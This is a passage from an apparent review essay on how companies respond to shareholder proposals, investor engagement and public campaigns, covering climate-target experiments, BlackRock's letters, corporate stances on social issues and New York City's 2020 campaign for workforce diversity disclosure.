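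Most proposals that win majorities concern corporate governance, such as how shareholders elect directors or whether the company can block a takeover. *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) examined 620 proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004. Boards became much more willing to implement them over that period. A board's decision depended mainly on the type of proposal and the pressure behind it, including the size of the vote and the influence of the shareholder who filed it. How well the company was governed, by conventional measures, made little difference.

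Directors also had a personal reason to comply, since outside directors who implemented a majority proposal were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats. In the decision rule from the previous section, a large majority raises B, what a company loses by refusing, whether or not the company had already taken a position. These results therefore favour pressure over disposition as an explanation for compliance, at least for governance requests that have already won a vote. They don't show whether companies that had spoken on the subject needed less pressure.

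Large investors often negotiate with companies in private, which they call engagement, instead of putting proposals to a vote. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2021) covers 1,654 engagements on environmental and social issues that investors conducted together between 2007 and 2015, with 960 listed companies in 63 countries. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported network of investors, coordinated the engagements and recorded whether each one met its goals. On average, 26 organisations took part in each engagement.

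When one or more of the investors took the lead, the success rate was 26% to 39% higher, depending on the statistical model. It was also higher when the lead investor came from the company's own country, and when the group was larger and held more of the company's shares. But investors were more likely to lead when they had a large stake in the company, and they may have volunteered for cases that looked winnable. Some of the apparent benefit of leadership could therefore be a selection effect.

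Before the investors approached them, the target companies already had better environmental, social and governance ratings than others in the same country and industry. Dimson and colleagues suggest that investors may have picked prominent companies with a reputation for responsibility that they would not want to lose. If so, the investors were relying on companies' fear of looking inconsistent, but they were also approaching companies that probably had to change little to agree. A high success rate among such companies would not show whether that fear or the ease of agreeing mattered more.

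*Active Ownership* (2015), an earlier study by the same researchers, covered one investment company's 2,152 engagements with US companies. About 18% succeeded. Success was more likely when the target company had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make the change, which fits Durand and colleagues' argument that companies need both willingness and ability to respond. It also helped when the investment company worked with other investors, especially on environmental and social topics.

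In both studies, shareholder returns improved after successful engagements and did not change after unsuccessful ones. Dimson and colleagues argue that investors are therefore unlikely to have merely picked companies that were going to do well anyway. The comparison doesn't prove that engagement caused the better returns, because a well-run company may be both easier to persuade and more likely to outperform.

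Past behaviour may help investors predict which companies will act. *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* looks at past proposals that were either withdrawn or that the company tried to exclude, and scores managers' receptivity by the share that were withdrawn. Its estimates imply that companies with a score one standard deviation higher were about 6 percentage points more likely to take a substantive approach to social responsibility the following year if they faced an average mix of issues, but only about 2 points more likely if they faced demands on a single issue. A record of settling reflects managers' general attitude, however, and not their position on the new request.

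### When pressure makes things worse

David, Bloom and Hillman (2007) found in *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance* that managers were more likely to settle proposals from shareholders with power, legitimacy and an urgent claim. But companies that received proposals went on to perform worse on social issues. They suggest that managers divert money and attention from social performance to resisting outside pressure, and on this view settling can be one way of keeping control.

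Companies heading for trouble may also attract more proposals, which would produce the same pattern even if proposals did no harm. *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* tries harder to deal with this problem, but it measures the variety of demands, not their number. A company's variety score is one minus the sum of the squared shares of its proposals on each topic. If it receives two proposals on labour rights, one on emissions and one on animal welfare, its score is 1 − (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.625. If all four concern labour rights, its score is zero.

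In the regression tables, the fall in substantive adoption described earlier is 7.7 percentage points for variety across issues and 7.5 for variety across the groups filing proposals. The paper's abstract swaps these figures, but the introduction gives them correctly. On average, 42.8% of companies took a substantive approach, so either figure is a relative fall of more than a sixth.

In the paper's check using waves of similar proposals, substantive action falls by 7.7 points when demands are more varied across issues and by 12.9 points when they are more varied across groups. The method assumes that a wave affects a company only by making the demands it faces more varied. That is doubtful, because a wave also gives the company another proposal to deal with, and the extra work could itself reduce substantive action.

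Companies facing more varied demands were also more likely to adopt formal policies on eight subjects, with increases ranging from 3.4% for health and safety to 12.1% for carbon emissions. Yet their results were generally worse, with more accidents and higher emissions of some pollutants. The paper interprets this as symbolic adoption, but it counts all policies, reports and training programmes as symbolic, and only outcomes such as accident rates as substantive. Many shareholder proposals are requests for such a policy or report, so a company could do everything its shareholders requested and be classed as more symbolic in these data.

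Shareholders can avoid some of the harm by sponsoring proposals jointly. When different kinds of shareholder, such as a union and a church, did so, companies were about 10 percentage points more likely to take a substantive approach. In the same model, this roughly offsets the effect of one standard deviation of extra variety across groups. Joint sponsorship did not offset the effect of variety across issues, perhaps because a company still has limited money and attention to divide among them.

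### What a withdrawn proposal shows

Several of these studies treat a withdrawn proposal as a sign that the company gave way. Suppose shareholders ask two companies to publish a target for cutting emissions. One has already drafted a target and agrees to publish it. The other had no such plan and agrees after two difficult meetings. The shareholders withdraw both proposals, and both companies receive the highest possible score for receptivity, although only the second changed its plans.

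A shareholder might also withdraw a proposal in return for very little, such as a meeting with members of the company's social responsibility committee. Only companies with such a committee can offer this, so these offers could explain part of the rise in receptivity that McDonnell and colleagues found. Shareholders may even withdraw without any agreement, because they missed a deadline or expected the company to exclude the proposal.

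Some settlements do lead to action. Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998) obtained the private correspondence between TIAA-CREF, a large US pension manager, and 45 companies it approached about governance between 1992 and 1996. TIAA-CREF reached agreement more than 95% of the time, usually without a vote, and the researchers independently confirmed that at least 87% of the companies then took steps to comply. This is good evidence that most settlements are carried out, but weaker evidence that shareholders caused the changes. Some of the companies might have made them unprompted, and few shareholders have as much weight as TIAA-CREF.

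Requests for sustainability reports had less encouraging results. McDonnell and colleagues found 194 proposals that asked for one, but only three cases in which a company published its first report in the year after such a proposal. Three out of 194 is not a success rate, because many of the proposals asked companies that already published reports to add material. Still, these proposals rarely led directly to a first report, although companies that received more proposals of all kinds were somewhat more likely to start reporting.

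The evidence suggests that some withdrawn proposals influenced companies while others asked for things the companies were ready to grant anyway, but nobody has measured the share of each. Votes are easier to study. A company where a proposal wins 51% is probably much like one where it wins 49%, so researchers can compare the two and attribute later differences to the result. They can't make this comparison for withdrawn proposals, which never go to a vote.

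Shareholder proposals could still provide a fairer test of prior positions than any of these studies has made. In the sample used by *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure*, companies that received proposals got an average of 2.57 in a year. Researchers could compare how the same company answered proposals on subjects where it had already taken a supportive public position and on subjects where it had said nothing. The managers, investors and general attitude to activists would be the same in both cases. Researchers would still have to read the settlement terms, where these are public, and check what the company was already doing on each subject.

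## Investors' letters asking companies for climate targets and disclosure

Shareholders who file proposals choose which companies to approach, so we can't tell from their records what those companies would have done unasked. *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) avoids this problem with a randomized experiment. The researchers worked with an index provider, a firm that designs the lists of shares that index funds copy. In February 2022 the provider wrote to 300 companies, which the researchers had drawn at random from 1,227, and asked them to commit to a science-based climate target. A year later, 21.0% of them had committed, compared with 15.7% of the companies that got no letter. Heeb and Kölbel had publicly registered their design and outcome measure in advance, so they could not switch to a more favorable measure afterwards.

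### What the letter asked for

A science-based target is a company's target for cutting its greenhouse gas emissions at a pace that fits the Paris Agreement's limits on global warming. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) approves these targets and keeps a public register of them. Its founders include the UN Global Compact and CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate data.

To join, a company sends a letter promising to develop a target, and then has 24 months to submit one for approval. If it misses the deadline, the register lists it as "removed". Under the rules at the time, a first target had to be five to ten years away, and a target for total emissions had to cut them by at least 4.2% a year. The company had to count emissions from its own operations and the energy it bought, as well as those from its suppliers and the use of its products if these made up more than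 40% of the total. Sun and Jia (2025) point out that approval covers how ambitious a target is, but not how the company plans to meet it.

The first step therefore costs little, but the second can be expensive. The index provider's chief executive signed the letter, which asked the chair of each company's board for the first step by the end of 2022. It explained that the company belonged to at least one of the provider's climate indices and would need an approved target to stay in, and set out the timetable for exclusion. It added that large investors with several trillion dollars in combined assets backed the most ambitious index. It also asked the company to fill in a short survey and offered a conversation with the provider's specialists.

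The paper does not name the provider, but it may be Qontigo. *Corporate engagement as an index provider* (Qontigo, 2022) describes a very similar campaign that also began in February 2022, among companies in Qontigo's STOXX climate indices.

### What the threat was worth

In all but one of the indices, the weight of a company that had made no commitment would shrink to zero by March 2025. If the company had sent a one-page commitment letter, its weight would shrink to zero by March 2030 instead. The remaining index had earlier cut-offs, March 2023 and March 2025.

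Little money was certain to move if a company lost its place in the indices. The exchange-traded funds that directly copied these indices held just over $100 million, or about $51,000 for each of the 1,964 companies in them if split evenly. The average company in the experiment had a market value of about $24 billion. Larger investors also licensed the indices, but Heeb and Kölbel could not find out how much of these investors' money tracked them. Funds copying all providers' indices of this kind held about €62 billion, or roughly €32 million per company if split the same way. That is less than 0.2% of the average company's value, and a company would risk losing it only if the other providers applied similar rules.

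Under the decision rule used earlier, companies probably stood to lose little by refusing, but also little in the short term by agreeing. Some may have cared more about how it would look to be dropped from a climate index than about the shares that funds would sell.

The companies that received no letter faced the same exclusion rules, which the provider had published. The experiment therefore measures the effect of telling companies about an existing threat and asking them to act, not the effect of the threat itself. It also cannot separate the effect of the request from the effects of the chief executive's signature or the mention of powerful investors.

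### About sixteen extra commitments

Of the 927 companies in the control group, which got no letter, 146 committed anyway. At the same rate, about 47 of the 300 companies that got a letter would probably have committed without one. Since 63 did commit, the letters produced about 16 extra commitments, or one for every 19 letters.

Without a control group, the provider could have claimed 63 successes, about three-quarters of which would have happened anyway. The same may be true of many of the successes in *Active Ownership*, which had no control group. Climate pledges were spreading fast at the time of the experiment. Among 1,972 large companies, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) count 70 long-term net-zero commitments in 2019 and 1,236 in 2024. Companies that received a letter asking for such a pledge in those years would often have made one without it.

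The estimate of 16 is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.3-percentage-point gap runs from about 0.1 to 10.4 points, or from almost no extra commitments to about 31. The result is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.036). It held when Heeb and Kölbel controlled for country, industry, size and emissions, and when they dropped 13 companies that turned out to have committed before the letters went out.

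The next table separates the companies that had only promised a target from those with an approved one. The expected figures are the control group's rates multiplied by 300 companies, rounded to whole numbers.

| Status after a year | No letter (927) | Letter (300) | Expected among 300 without a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved target | 42 (4.5%) | 12 (4.0%) | 14 |
| Promise to set a target | 104 (11.2%) | 51 (17.0%) | 34 |
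| Neither | 781 (84.3%) | 237 (79.0%) | 253 |

After one year, the letter had led companies to say they would act, and these promises accounted for all of the gain. This doesn't show that the promises were empty, because a year is a short time to develop a target and get it approved.

### Did earlier positions matter?

The experiment provides almost no evidence on this, partly because Heeb and Kölbel removed 672 companies before the random draw, about a third of those in the indices, that had already set or committed to a science-based target. These were the companies whose prior position matched the request exactly. They also removed 63 large emitters that another investor coalition was already pressing to set targets.

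Many of the remaining companies had probably said something about climate change. Some may have had their own emissions targets that the SBTi had not approved, and some probably reported their emissions to CDP. The paper divides companies only by size, total emissions and emissions relative to company value, not by earlier targets or disclosure. Its estimates imply that the letter raised commitments by about 7 points among the larger half of companies and 3 points among the smaller half, with similar gaps for the two measures of emissions. Only the effects in the larger and higher-emitting halves are significant at the 10% level. That doesn't establish a difference between the halves, because the uncertainty about each estimate is larger than the gap between them.

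The second reason is that the sample was too small. Suppose CDP's records showed that half of the companies had already published a climate target. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the letter's effect between the two halves only if that difference were at least about 15 points. The effect across all companies was only 5.3 points. Even if the letter had worked only on companies with a target, raising their rate by 10.5 points and leaving the others unchanged, the test would have had about an even chance of detecting the difference, so a finding of "no difference" would have been weak evidence that the effect was the same in both halves.

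Heeb and Kölbel limit their conclusion to low-cost requests, sent at a high level and backed by a credible threat of exclusion. *Engagement Experiment* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2024) registered a later trial without that threat, in which a minority shareholder asked 28 of 56 large companies to set up a board committee on environmental and social issues. The registry shows no results. With so few companies, even if none of the other 28 set up a committee, at least six of those asked would have to do so for the difference to pass the usual 5% significance test.

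### Did the promises lead to lower emissions?

An updated abstract of the index experiment (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024, *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*) gives longer-term results. Within two years, the share of companies that had committed to a target or set one was 6.4 percentage points higher because of the letter, so the companies without a letter had not caught up. After four years, the letter had reduced recipients' reported carbon emissions by about 18%. The researchers detected no effect on companies' market value.

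If the emissions result holds up, it is much more important than the commitments, because it would be substantive adoption. It is also surprisingly large. A gain of 6.4 points among 300 companies is about 19 extra companies. If the 18% is a simple average over all the companies that received the letter, those 19 would lower it by only 6.4% even if they cut their emissions to zero. The letter may also have changed what other companies did, for instance by leading companies that would have committed anyway to cut faster, or chance or changes in reporting may account for part of the result. The abstract gives neither a margin of error nor the number of promised targets that the SBTi approved.

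Other evidence on whether companies keep climate promises is mixed. The SBTi reported that companies with approved targets cut their emissions more than others between 2015 and 2021, but Sun and Jia note that many of them already had better records. *Decarbonization Commitments* (Kacperczyk 2025) presents data from 2021 in which 72% of companies with pledges had cut their emissions over the previous ten years more slowly than their targets required. A ten-year average can include years before a company made its pledge, so this figure may overstate how many companies broke their promises. Over the previous three years, the share was 56%.

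Some companies drop their targets. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports research on goals that more than 1,000 companies had set for 2020. Companies postponed or erased over 30% of these goals. Finnair, for example, promised in 2017 to lower the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% from 2013 levels. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention that target, and the airline had set two new ones for 2025 and 2045. A company can't drop a promise to the SBTi as quietly, because it doesn't control the register.

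### Who commits to climate targets

*Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) is an observational study of which companies choose to commit to cutting emissions. The 2021 draft covers 17,385 listed companies in 66 countries from 2011 to 2019. Of these, 1,957 had reported an emissions target to CDP and 455 had joined the SBTi. Bolton and Kacperczyk used each company's emissions, size, finances and other characteristics in one year to predict whether it would have a commitment the next.

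Bolton and Kacperczyk found that, within the same industry and allowing for size, companies with lower direct emissions were more likely to commit. A given company was also less likely to have a commitment in years when its emissions were higher. They estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in direct emissions went with a 25% lower likelihood of a CDP commitment and a 20% lower likelihood of joining the SBTi. Before adjusting for industry and size, the companies that committed were heavier polluters, mostly because they were bigger and worked in different industries.

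Emissions matter less in practice than these figures suggest, because the paper measures them on a logarithmic scale. An increase of one standard deviation (2.92) on that scale means multiplying emissions by about 19, and few companies' emissions change that much. Commitment rates also differed widely between industries, and not simply according to how much they pollute. Multi-utilities, which supply services such as electricity and gas, had a CDP commitment in 49% of yearly observations, the highest share of any industry, compared with 14% for oil, gas and fuel companies.

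High emitters that did commit also tended to promise slower cuts and were less likely to tighten their targets later. Companies tended to measure their progress from a year of unusually high emissions, which made the targets easier to reach. Bolton and Kacperczyk then matched companies that committed with others of similar size in the same industry. The committed companies' emissions fell more over the following year, but the effect had largely disappeared after three years. *Firm Commitments* concludes in its published abstract that the movements were "successful in drawing the willing" and that the companies with most need to cut emissions resisted more.

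That conclusion describes which companies made commitments. Most of these companies' decisions are not linked to a particular request, so it doesn't show which companies a request would persuade. Those that made commitments might have cut their emissions anyway.

Two of the paper's findings bear more directly on prior positions. Companies that already disclosed their emissions were more likely to make commitments, and companies that had joined either CDP's or the SBTi's programme were more likely to join the other. Fear of looking inconsistent, managers' values or existing practice could each explain this pattern. For example, a company in one programme may already have measured the emissions covered by the other. Bolton and Kacperczyk suggest that joining one programme may make it easier to join the other, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

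### BlackRock's public letters and private talks

BlackRock, an asset manager that held more than $7 trillion when researchers studied its letters, makes a much vaguer request of many more companies. Since 2012 its chief executive, Larry Fink, has published an annual letter to the chief executives of the companies BlackRock invests in. The early letters were mostly about long-term growth and corporate governance. In later ones, Fink asked companies to disclose how environmental and social risks affected them and what they were doing about those risks. He set no target that a company could accept or refuse, so it is hard to tell whether a company has agreed.

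The researchers therefore compared the language of each letter with that of the announcements US companies filed with the SEC before and after it appeared. They used cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of word counts and measures how closely the proportions match. Suppose a letter used only two words, "climate" three times and "tax" four times. A filing that used "climate" four times and "tax" three times would score (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where each 5 is the length of one list treated as a vector, √(3² + 4²). A filing that used only "tax" would score 0.8.

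The sample covered 3,550 companies. In the 30 days after a letter, filings by companies in which BlackRock held at least 5% of the shares moved closer to the letter's language. The change in similarity was 22% more positive than at other companies. There was no such pattern for holdings by Vanguard or State Street, BlackRock's two closest rivals. The BlackRock pattern remained when the researchers excluded companies that BlackRock had approached in private. This makes it more likely that the letters themselves had some influence, although BlackRock's share of each company was not random.

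The change was in the topics companies wrote about, and a company could write about climate regulation in order to oppose it. But BlackRock later sided with managers more often in shareholder votes at companies whose language had moved closer to its letter, so it probably didn't read the filings as opposition.

The result most relevant to companies' prior positions concerns lobbying. Some of the letters asked companies to support particular public policies, and there was some evidence that companies in BlackRock's portfolio then lobbied more on those issues. The effect was stronger among companies that were more likely to share BlackRock's policy preferences beforehand. But the researchers inferred where companies stood from their likely preferences, not from public positions dated before the letters. A company might also have already planned to lobby on the issue when the letter arrived.

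*Can shareholder engagement drive meaningful corporate climate action*, a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, covers nearly 6,000 private talks that BlackRock held with companies about climate risk between 2020 and 2023. Over the following two years, the companies BlackRock had approached became 4.4 percentage points more likely to adopt a science-based target, compared with a base rate of 8%. This effect was concentrated among companies with high emissions and high climate risk, whereas "Firm Commitments" found this group the hardest to draw in. Companies that had never answered CDP's questionnaire became more than 11 percentage points more likely to start doing so.

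So investors could still persuade some companies that had not disclosed before. The result can't show that these companies were easier to persuade than those that had already disclosed, because only a company that doesn't yet answer the questionnaire can start answering it. BlackRock also chose companies with high emissions and exposure to regulation, and some of them may have been about to act for other reasons. The researchers compared changes at these companies with changes at similar ones, which reduces this problem, whereas random selection would have removed it. They also found that emissions from the companies' own operations and purchased energy fell by 7.5% a year relative to similar companies, but emissions from suppliers and products did not change.

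### Small investors and Chinese polluters

Retail investors, individuals who own shares, have much less power than BlackRock and can't threaten to drop a company from an index. *Do firms respond to calls for environmental improvements made by retail investors?* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether companies respond to them anyway. China's environment ministry publishes hourly emissions readings from major polluting plants, which show when a plant breaks its legal limit. The researchers assigned polluting companies in advance, at random, to a control group or one of three treatment groups. When a company in a treatment group broke a limit, the researchers posted a request on the official website where investors question its managers.

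One group of companies received only a request to fix the problem. A second group was also told that the investor would publicise the problem on social media, which the researchers then did. Companies in the third group were asked to disclose in their filings how they would fix the problem. Overall, 36.4% of the companies replied with specific information about the violation and their plans to prevent another.

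The share of days on which the treated plants broke a limit fell from 16.2% in the four weeks before the request to 12.0% in the twelve weeks after it. The draft's abstract reports this fall of 4.2 percentage points, but the control group's rate also fell by 0.6 points. Compared with the control group, the daily rate fell by 3.0 points with the social media threat, 2.6 with the simple request and 1.9 with the request for disclosure. The companies asked for disclosure added the most environmental information to their next annual filings, but their violation rate fell the least, although the differences between the three groups are small.

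The ministry's monitors recorded the pollution, so a company could not satisfy the request with an announcement alone. Other plants owned by the same companies also broke their limits less often, so the companies did not just move the pollution elsewhere.

However, all of these companies were already breaking the law, so the request asked them to meet an existing duty, not to adopt a new policy. Wong and colleagues compared companies by state ownership and by how polluted the plant's province was, not by what the companies had said about the environment. Requests worked better in cleaner provinces and at companies the state did not own. State-owned companies cut violations only when the request came with publicity. Wong and colleagues suggest that some commitment to the environment may be needed before investors' pressure works, but a province's air quality is a poor guide to any one company's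 commitment. Cleaner provinces may instead have stricter regulators, who give a company more reason to worry when someone publicly points out a violation.

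## Corporate statements on social issues, and a request for workforce data that followed them

The climate studies recorded companies' emissions, size and owners, but rarely what the companies had said before an investor wrote to them. In 2020 New York City's comptroller, who advises the city's pension funds on their investments, wrote to 67 large companies because they had recently issued statements supporting racial equality or diversity. He asked them to publish figures on the race and sex of their staff, and about half agreed within three months. How much their statements influenced that decision depends partly on why companies make such statements.

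### Where public positions come from

*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,917 public stances by 836 companies. Each company was in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at some point between January 2008 and June 2025. The stances concern nine issues on which the Democratic and Republican party platforms disagree, including climate change, race, abortion and gun control.

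The researchers searched three news agencies and four press-release services for articles that mentioned both a company and one of the issues. Grouping reports of the same story left about 52,000 stories. Language models then picked out those in which the company or its chief executive took a side. The researchers read 200 of the resulting stances and found that 3.5% were not stances. Comparisons with other lists suggest that the method missed fewer than 10% of stances. It was weakest on articles that named a company as one of many, so it may overlook some companies that only signed a joint letter.

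Until 2018 the average company took about 0.5 stances a year. The figure rose to 2.0 in 2021 and fell to 0.7 in 2024. Climate change accounted for 63% of all stances, and gender, race and LGBTQ rights for another 30%. At least 86% of the stances on each issue were liberal.

The number of new stances fell after 2021, but this doesn't mean that companies withdrew their old ones. The dataset counts a public reversal as a stance for the other side, as it did with Wells Fargo's exit from a climate alliance of banks in January 2025. It doesn't record when a company quietly deletes a web page.

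A few companies account for many of the stances. Over 17 years, 211 of the 836 companies took none, while the ten most vocal took more than 1,200 in total. Companies with over 100,000 employees averaged 2.6 stances a year, compared with 0.3 for those with fewer than 10,000. Companies that sell to consumers also took stances more often than companies of similar size that sell to other businesses. Comparing companies that have a public position with those that don't therefore also means comparing large, well-known companies with smaller, more obscure ones, which probably receive fewer requests.

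In about 73% of the stances, the company publicised something it was doing or planned to do in its own operations, such as a hiring initiative. In another 24%, it expressed support for a cause without giving a business reason, and in 3% it cited its own interests. This supports the earlier suggestion that a public position is often an announcement of existing practice. Stances on race were less tied to practice, since up to half of them expressed support without giving a business reason.

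Positions also depend on who runs the company. Conway and colleagues found that, across 65 cases, companies that gained a top executive registered as a Democrat took 0.34 more liberal stances that year, an increase of 47% over the average, but the effect faded within a year. This gives some support to the idea that managers' values influence both statements and later agreement, but such a brief effect is a poor basis for predicting how a company will answer a letter five years later.

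Taking a public stance can also raise a company's revenue. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) studied 116 controversial stances using card payments that covered about a fifth of US consumption. In the month after a widely known stance, the consumers who agreed with it most spent 19% more at the company, and those who opposed it most spent 12% less. A stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about raised revenue by 3% that month, with no clear effect later. Companies mostly took the side that their customers and employees already favoured. For a large retailer, a month of extra sales could easily outweigh the distant risk that a pension fund will cite the statement in a request to the company.

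### Advocacy campaigns, boycotts and the news

If outside pressure led companies to take public stances, they should take more of them after a campaign against them. Conway and colleagues tested this with records from Sigwatch, a consultancy that tracks advocacy groups' campaigns, which range from published criticism to large protests. They kept only campaigns at least six months away from any other campaign against the same company, which left the 899 campaigns mentioned earlier, against 357 companies between 2011 and 2023. They then tracked how many stances each company took per month before and after the campaign, adjusting for the general trend among all companies.

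The number did not rise significantly in the month of the campaign or in any of the next six months. Environmental campaigns did not lead to significantly more stances in favour of climate action either. In the articles, only 11% of stances appeared to be responses to a criticism or an attack.

This result is weaker evidence about policies. A company can agree to a campaign's demand privately, change a supplier without announcing it, or take a year to decide. A campaign against animal testing could succeed without producing a stance on any of the nine issues. The researchers also had to leave out companies under constant attack, which may be the ones that respond most. But because most stances in the data announce a company's own practices, the result is some evidence that isolated campaigns don't lead to many announced changes on these nine issues within six months.

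News coverage had a much clearer effect. Conway and colleagues identified 40 isolated peaks in news coverage of an issue and 38 in Google searches. For each peak, they compared companies' stances on that issue with their stances on the other issues. Stances on the issue jumped in the month of the peak and then subsided. Companies seem to speak when a subject is being widely discussed rather than when a campaigner singles them out. A statement from such a month may reveal little about what the company will care about later, though the study did not test this.

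McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, seem to have found the opposite. They looked at boycotts reported in major national newspapers between 1990 and 2005, and counted the socially beneficial activities that each target announced in press releases over the following six months. Boycotted companies announced more of these activities, especially if they already had a good reputation. Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* puts the increase at up to 30% and describes it as philanthropy, but McDonnell and King counted announcements, not money.

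The two studies use the same six-month period, and both rely heavily on press releases. The main difference is probably what they count. McDonnell and King include any voluntary act that benefits society, whereas Conway and colleagues include only stances on nine divisive issues. A company under attack has good reason to publicize something that nobody objects to, such as a donation to a food bank. A boycott reported in a national newspaper is also a more serious threat than many of the campaigns in Sigwatch's records. Finally, an average over 357 companies could hide a response among the few with a reputation to protect.

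McDonnell and King explain the extra announcements as a way of diluting bad publicity. A press release about good works lets a company improve its image without mentioning the boycott or conceding anything. They give the example of Walmart, which donated to communities after protests against its new stores. On this account, a company with a virtuous image responds more to pressure, but it responds with good works it chooses itself, which do little for people who wanted it to change a particular policy.

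King and McDonnell also found, in *Good Firms, Good Targets* (2015), that companies that had cultivated a socially responsible image were more likely to face boycotts. They suggest that campaigners target these companies because their misconduct is more noticeable and attacking them attracts more attention. The comptroller's campaign openly used a similar strategy.

### The comptroller's letters

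On 1 July 2020, about five weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, New York City Comptroller Scott Stringer and three of the city's pension funds wrote to the chief executives of 67 companies in the S&P 100, an index of the largest US companies. They asked each company to publish its EEO-1 report (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Stringer and Three New York City Retirement Systems Call on 67...*, 2020). Federal rules require private employers with at least 100 staff to file this form, which gives the number of employees of each race and sex in ten job categories, including senior management. The government keeps individual companies' forms confidential.

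Stringer mainly argued that companies that had condemned racism should, to be consistent, let others see how they themselves hired and promoted people. Michael Garland, who led the comptroller's work on corporate governance, said in JUST Capital's *How Corporate Transparency on Racial Equity is Driving Investment Decisions*, "We have no way to tell what's real and what's not." Stringer also argued in the letters that publishing the data would take little extra work, because companies already had to compile it. Some companies objected that the government's job categories didn't match their own structure. The comptroller's office replied that they could publish an explanation alongside the form.

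The letters asked for a written commitment by 30 August to publish the form from 2021. A company that refused risked a shareholder proposal or votes against its directors.

In terms of the earlier decision rule, agreeing to the request had little downside, refusing carried a credible penalty, and the companies' recent public statements would make a refusal look hypocritical. Compliance was also easy to check, because a company either publishes the form or doesn't. Nearly 30% of the thousand or so largest US companies already released some figures on race, according to JUST Capital, a non-profit research organisation, but only 4% released the whole form or equivalent data. By asking for the form itself, Stringer made it harder for companies to respond with only a few flattering percentages.

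*Comptroller Stringer and NYC Retirement Systems Announce 34 S&P 100 Companies...* (2020), released on 28 September, reported that 34 of the 67 had published the form or promised to, among them Amazon, General Motors and Goldman Sachs. The comptroller's office then filed shareholder proposals at 24 of the companies that had not agreed. More of them then did, and by early February 2021 about 15 of the proposals still seemed likely to go to a vote, according to Garland's *New York City Launches Campaign for Company Diversity Disclosure* in Proxy Preview. The most recent of the office's counts below comes from *NYC Comptroller and Pension Fund Trustees Announce Agreements With 11 Companies* (2022).

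| Date | S&P 100 companies publishing the form or promising to |
|---|---|
| July 2020, before the letters | 14 |
| September 2020 | 48 |
| February 2021 | 66 |
| March 2022 | at least 85 |

The office credits its campaign with 52 new companies by February 2021. Those 52 and the 15 that still faced a vote add up to 67, the number of companies that received a letter, which suggests that all 52 came from the original list. If so, 78% of the companies on that list had agreed within eight months, and much of the increase from 51% came after the office began filing proposals.

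Home Depot was one of the 52. Every year since 1998, shareholders had proposed that it publish the form, and it had resisted, so nothing permanent about the company can explain why it agreed this time. The protests, the pension funds' threat and the example of other companies all came in 2020, and it is impossible to say which of them persuaded Home Depot.

Other companies kept refusing. DuPont and Union Pacific both announced in June 2020 that they valued diversity, but then opposed proposals to publish their workforce data, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Stringer and NYC Funds to Urge Vote Yes on Race, Gender...*.

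### Why the letters can't show that statements led to disclosure

The comptroller wrote only to companies that had made statements on social issues. Half of them agreed to disclose their workforce data, but half of the silent companies might also have agreed if asked. He wanted disclosure, so he had no reason to send letters just to test this.

The figures for other companies suggest that the campaign itself had an effect. In the Russell 1000, a broader index of about a thousand companies, the share publishing the form or equivalent data rose from 4% in September 2020 to 11% a year later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Workforce Diversity Data Disclosure* (2022). That is about 70 more companies. If these included all 52 companies credited to the comptroller, only about 18 of the other 900 or so had started publishing, an increase of 2 percentage points.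 The companies that received letters were much larger and more prominent than the rest, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. None of these counts separates companies that had made statements from those that had not.

The S&P 100 allows a rough comparison. Of its companies, 14 were already publishing the data, 67 received letters, and the other 19 were in neither group. At least 85 companies in the index had agreed by March 2022. If all 67 letter recipients had agreed by then, so had at least 4 of the 19. If the last 15 holdouts among the 67 had not agreed, all 19 must have. The rate among the 19 could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to 100%, compared with 78% to 100% among the 67 chosen for their statements.

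Even this range holds only if the index kept the same members and the starting count is right. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported a separate count of 91 companies in March 2022, up from 25 in 2020. Some of the 19 may have made statements that the comptroller's office missed, and by 2022 the office was also pressing companies that weren't on its original list. Still, at least a few large companies seem to have agreed even though they weren't on the list of companies that had made statements.

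The statements and the disclosures may also have had a common cause. *We analyzed racial justice statements from the 500 largest US companies*, by Tomaskovic-Devey, Quesada Velazco and Young, covers every such statement that Fortune 500 companies made after Floyd's murder. Most companies stayed silent, and only a fifth made strong commitments of money or changes to their practices. The companies that made strong commitments had more influential diversity staff, as measured by how many had previously worked at other companies prominent in the field. In 2022, companies with such staff were also more likely to support affirmative action before the Supreme Court. A well-established diversity department could have written the statement in June 2020 and then argued for releasing the data in August.

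### What companies withheld

Outsiders usually can't tell what is in a report that a company refuses to publish, but in this case they eventually could. In 2018 a journalist at the Center for Investigative Reporting began requesting federal contractors' EEO-1 forms under freedom of information law. In April 2023, after a long legal dispute, the government released the 2016 to 2020 forms of about 19,000 contractors that had not objected.

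Bourveau, Flam and Le (*Behind the Curtain of Workforce Diversity*, 2026) used the release to study 830 large listed companies. They searched archived websites to see which companies had already published their forms. The share that had done so rose from 0.8% in 2016 to 15% in 2020 and averaged 6.4%. Because they also had the other companies' forms, they could compare the published forms with the unpublished ones.

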